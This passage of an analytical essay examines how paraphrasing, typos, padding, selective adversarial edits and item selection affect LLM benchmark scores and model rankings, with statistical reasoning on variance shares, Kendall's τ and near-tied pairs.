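| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 | 21.6 | −3.2 |

Paraphrasing made little difference to most of the models. *Brittlebench* suggests that models may cope well with free rewording, or that GPT-4o may make questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

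The default setting for typing errors gives each word a 50 per cent chance of being misspelt, a far higher error rate than most users would have. Yu and colleagues altered at most 10 per cent of the words in their French questions, and their models lost less than two points. GPT-5 checked 2,400 of the riskiest variants and found only five that had lost essential information. But human annotators agreed with GPT-5 on 94 per cent of cases, and since GPT-5 flagged almost none, the annotators probably flagged about 6 per cent.

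GPT-5 lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points under each of ten changes, including extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than about one point. Such similar losses from unrelated changes suggest a difference in how the runs were set up, so I would not treat its 4.6-point loss from paraphrasing as strong evidence that it is sensitive to rewording.

Some of the padding results also seem to come from scoring faults. Llama-3.1-8B got only 10.7 per cent right, far below chance, when the prompt included worked examples and was surrounded by quotation marks. The scorer counts only options inside an answer tag, and the model may often have left the tag out. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B scored only 53.8 per cent before any perturbation, whereas the older Llama-3.1-70B solved 97.2 per cent of the problems that Yang and colleagues used from the same benchmark.

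Other scores fall because the perturbation changes the task. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, splitting and misspelling words cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent. The models copied the broken words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs wouldn't run. This is a weakness if users type like that, but the lower score doesn't show much about whether the model understood the problem.

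### What the wording share measures

*Brittlebench* also splits the variance of the right-or-wrong marks into a part between base items, which it calls item difficulty, and a part within them, which it attributes to wording. These are the quantities *B* and *W* from the calculation of clustered standard errors. Its brittleness score is

*W*/(*B* + *W*),

or one minus the intraclass correlation. In the earlier example with 50 base items, two of them sensitive, the score would be 38 per cent. For most of the open models in *Brittlebench* it was roughly half, and for the two commercial models it was above a quarter.

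A model can have a high wording share and still make few errors. If it fails one variant in 20 of every base item, its accuracy is 95 per cent, but its wording share is 100 per cent because all the items are equally hard for it. A model that solves every variant of 60 per cent of the items and fails every variant of the rest has a wording share of zero.

The share also includes sampling noise. The full split has three parts:

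total variance = item difficulty + wording + sampling noise.

*Brittlebench* ran each variant once, so it can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. If a model gets an item right half the time under any wording, that item adds 0.25 to the variance attributed to wording, even though wording has no effect. The paper assumes this noise is small because its models generate text almost deterministically, and it calls its figure an upper bound on the effect of wording.

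Running every variant twice would separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. If the model answers a variant correctly with probability *q*, two runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is twice the noise variance. Half of the average disagreement rate therefore estimates the noise variance. For example, if the variance within items is 0.08 and the two runs disagree on 10 per cent of variants, noise accounts for 0.05 and wording for the remaining 0.03.

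Even without noise, the share can't show whether there are sensitive base items. If quotation marks make a model fail on nearly every item, each item it normally solves gains some within-item variance, even though no item is more sensitive than the others. To find sensitive items, a designer should first subtract the average effect of each perturbation.

### Two ways of counting a changed ranking

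In the most quoted result from *Brittlebench*, a single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) seemed to find the opposite in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models. Between 15 and 30 per cent of questions, on average, received more than one answer across the six versions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases (28 of the 34 on MMLU), but the rankings stayed much the same.

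Lunardi and colleagues measured how well rankings survive rewording with Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings. Without ties, the share of pairs of models that swap order is (1 − τ)/2. Their values were all above 0.9, so fewer than about 5 per cent of pairs swapped. With 34 models, that is fewer than about 28 of 561 pairs. By the *Brittlebench* criterion, any one of those swaps would count as a changed ranking.

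Six models form 15 pairs, and a case counts towards the 63 per cent if just one pair swaps places. *Brittlebench* also gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orders and 0.94 for six models after one swap of neighbours. Without worked examples, the correlations averaged 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, equivalent to two or three such swaps, and 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with line breaks and quotation marks. So the two studies' results for paraphrase are mostly consistent, and padding, which Lunardi and colleagues didn't test, disrupts the rankings most.

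The 63 per cent also has no baseline. Two nearly equal models might change places even if someone reran the same questions, and with one run per prompt there is no way to tell how often that would happen.

### How far apart the models are

The models Lunardi and colleagues tested ranged in average accuracy from 24 to 87 per cent. The bottom six had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to guessing, as they would if they all chose the same option every time. If the rank correlation τ covers all 34 models, 168 of the 561 pairs compare one of these six with a better model, and rewording can hardly change the order within most of those pairs.

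Some of the models in *Brittlebench* had closer scores. Llama-3.3-70B led Llama-3.1-70B by 1.7 points on the original questions but trailed it on all three kinds of paraphrase. Qwen3-32B led the Llama models by about 15 points or more, and no paraphrase came close to closing that gap.

The chance that rewording reverses the ranking of two models depends heavily on the gap between their scores. Suppose a rewording changes each model's result on 15 per cent of the questions, gains and losses are equally likely, and the two models' changes are unrelated (Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between models in their filler experiment). The table gives the chance that the weaker model comes out ahead.

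| Gap on the original wording | 500 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 42% | 18% |
| 1 point | 34% | 3% |
| 2 points | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 2% | under 0.1% |

Whether a ranking survives rewording depends as much on the number of questions in the test as on the gap between the models' scores. Kostić and colleagues found that their rankings of 23 models hardly changed on MMLU but changed noticeably on SQuAD, where models find answers in Wikipedia passages, and on AMEGA, where they give free-text advice on clinical cases. The number of questions in each test probably explains the difference.

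| Test | Questions | τ after word changes | τ after syntax changes | Pairs swapped, of 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,858 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 to 3 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 9 to 16 |
| AMEGA | 135 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 14 to 16 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are fragile on complex tasks, but test size may also explain the pattern, because the three tests fall in the same order by stability as by size. Finding a phrase in a passage, as SQuAD requires, also isn't obviously more complex than answering MMLU's specialist questions. Their most striking example is GPT-4.1-Nano, which fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD after word changes. Judging by the published scores, that ranking appears to be based on how similar in meaning the answers are, and the models in 8th to 12th place started within 0.4 points of one another. On AMEGA, a language model grades the answers,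 so some of the movement may come from the grader.

### Lower scores in the same order

A ranking can survive a large drop in scores if all the models lose similar amounts. On MMLU, the 20 models in Kostić and colleagues' study that originally scored above 55 per cent all lost between 5.7 and 10.2 points when synonyms replaced words. The three that scored below 40 per cent lost less than three points, probably because their scores had little room to fall. This also weakens the study's finding that larger models are less robust on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss). On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models lost less.

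Faulty rewordings can lower scores without changing the models' order, so the stable order does not prove that the reworded questions were sound. For example, replacing a technical term with a synonym lowers the score of every model that handled the original term correctly.

The size of the loss is harder to reconcile across studies. Word changes lowered most models' MMLU scores by seven points or more in Kostić and colleagues' study, but barely lowered scores in *Brittlebench*, except for GPT-5's. This may be partly because the synonyms also replaced words in the answer options, as in the question about Maslow, whereas the GPT-4o paraphrases reworded the questions.

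Lunardi and colleagues also left the answer options unchanged, but their models still averaged about 54 per cent on paraphrases, compared with about 59 per cent on the originals. The two averages may not cover quite the same questions. Their models had to answer immediately with a single number, while the instruction in *Brittlebench* let models reason first. Reasoning greatly reduced the worst losses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1. But *Brittlebench* tested the effect of reasoning directly on Claude Opus 4.5, using three word-level perturbations, and the average loss fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-4o mini's paraphrases may simply have been worse, and Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases need more human checking.

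The paper also suggests memorisation as a possible cause of the lower scores, since more models did worse on the paraphrases of older benchmarks. This is a guess, because the correlation across six benchmarks was −0.33 and not significant.

### When a benchmark is nearly solved

When a benchmark is saturated, most models score close to the maximum, so the gaps between them are small. On Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned GSM8K questions, DeepSeek-R1 made one error and o1 made two. A single base item that is sensitive to rewording could reverse that order, even if rewording had no effect on the other items.

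*Brittlebench* uses saturation to explain why wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. It argues that many models already have similar knowledge, so they differ mainly in their robustness to surface changes. That might be true of MMLU, but it doesn't fit GPQA, where the nine open models tested by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues averaged 45 per cent. Uncertainty is a simpler explanation for GPQA, because when many questions are near the limit of a model's ability, wording will account for a large share of the variance even if the test is far from solved.

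*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* reports that two models that both scored 100 per cent differed roughly 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrase. It also cites rankings that held across 264,761 paraphrased questions, but Lunardi and colleagues' study used the same number of paraphrases, so this shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Edits that single out one model

The studies described so far apply the same kinds of change to every question. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* (2026) instead searches for edits that harm one chosen model. For each multiple-choice question, it looks for a small edit that changes that model's answer but not the answers of a few reference models. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) had done this earlier by adding the requirement about reference models to TextAttack, an existing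 program for attacking language models.

The 2026 study used MMLU's development set, which has five questions for each of 57 subjects. When Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were the targets, their accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points. The reference models lost at most 4 points, partly because the search rejected edits that affected them. Models that played no part in the search are a fairer comparison, and they lost at most 10 points.

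Without the constraint, the edits often harmed several models at once, so some must have exploited weaknesses that the models share or damaged the question itself. Some of the selective edits also damaged the question. On manual inspection, Qwen3.5-9B was more often affected by crude substitutions that corrupted a key term, whereas Gemma-3-12B was affected by near-synonyms and changes in tone or capitalization. The Gemma result is more worrying for benchmark designers because a careful writer could make such edits by accident.

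A search finds the worst wordings, so these figures don't show how often ordinary rewording would favour one model. A random set of paraphrases is unlikely to lower one model's score by 40 points without lowering the others. The study does show that someone who chooses the wording after seeing the answers can decide which model looks worse. It also found smaller-scale evidence that edits can selectively improve a model's score. The precautions for deleting items, such as fixing the rule before running any model, therefore apply to writing templates too.

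### Near ties and the choice of items

Rankings depend on the choice of base items as well as on their wording. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tested this with existing answers from thousands of models to five benchmarks. An item has differential item functioning (DIF), a term from educational testing, when two groups of equal ability perform differently on it. The groups here were model families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

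They first fitted a statistical model of each language model's abilities, ignoring its family. For each item, they then estimated how much better or worse each family did than those abilities predicted, and calculated the gap between the best and worst families on this measure. They kept the half of the items with the smallest gaps, weighted them to preserve the mix of topics and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid circularity, they chose the items using models from one set of owners (the people or organisations that published them) and ranked models from the others.

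Overall, the rankings on the reworded questions agreed well with the original ones (τ between 0.90 and 0.95). The next table covers only pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other. The last column comes from 1,000 random halves of each benchmark with the same mix of topics and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed with the selected half (%) | Reversed with a typical random half (%) |
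|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9 | 11.4 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8 | 34.7 |

If the new order were unrelated to the old one, about half the pairs would reverse, so on MMLU-Pro a lead of under one point was almost no help in predicting which model would lead on the selected half. As the last column shows, even a random half reversed between a ninth and a third of near ties, with the largest share on WinoGrande, the smallest benchmark.

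Near-tied models from the same family also reversed order about ten points more often with the selected half than with random halves on the first four benchmarks, so differences between families don't explain all of the excess. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, and a blinded comparison of the items' content found no topic or style that explained the differences. A different way of estimating ability gave the same pattern, with smaller effects on some benchmarks. Zheng and Yang note that the selected half isn't a better test than the full one, so the reversals don't show that the original order was wrong. Most of the models were variants of a few open families, and frontier models might behave differently.

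Uncertainty from the choice of base items adds to uncertainty from their wording, though Zheng and Yang didn't reword any questions. A designer can measure both at once by repeatedly drawing a random set of base items, with repeats allowed, then drawing one variant of each and counting how often model A beats model B. Reporting that "A led in 58 per cent of draws" is more honest than placing A fourth and B fifth. It makes sense to list two models as tied if they change places in a third of the draws.

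### A behavioural finding under paraphrase

Some benchmarks measure what models tend to do and have no correct answers. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether models put people and animals first even when an object is at much greater risk. In one of their 285 prompts, a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are out in the rain, and the model must say which it would bring under cover first. The four human raters always chose the object. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning off, chose the person or animal in 31 per cent of its answers.

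To test whether the result depended on how the prompts were phrased, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword each one. They kept a rewrite only if two other models both judged that it preserved the meaning, the constraints and the two options. This left 262 rewrites. The researchers read 50 of them and found no change of meaning. Four models then answered each rewrite four times.

| Model | Person or animal first, original (%) | Reworded (%) | Change in points, with 95 per cent interval |
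|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7 | 11.7 | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4 | 19.5 | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7 | 15.7 | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6 | 73.0 | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes is statistically reliable. The intervals are wide because the prompts come from only 34 basic scenes and the analysis treats prompts from the same scene as related. The interval for Jev, a model built to make structured decisions, includes a fall of 22 points. But the main finding holds despite the wide intervals. All four models still put the person or animal first far more often than the human raters did, and Jev still did so several times as often as the other three.

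The test is weaker evidence about single prompts. Each had only one rewrite, and opposite changes in different prompts could cancel out in the averages. Li, Chen and colleagues claim only that the result holds for the rewrites they tried. They would need several rewrites of each prompt and a separate rate for each of the 34 scenes to find out whether a few scenes account for the result.
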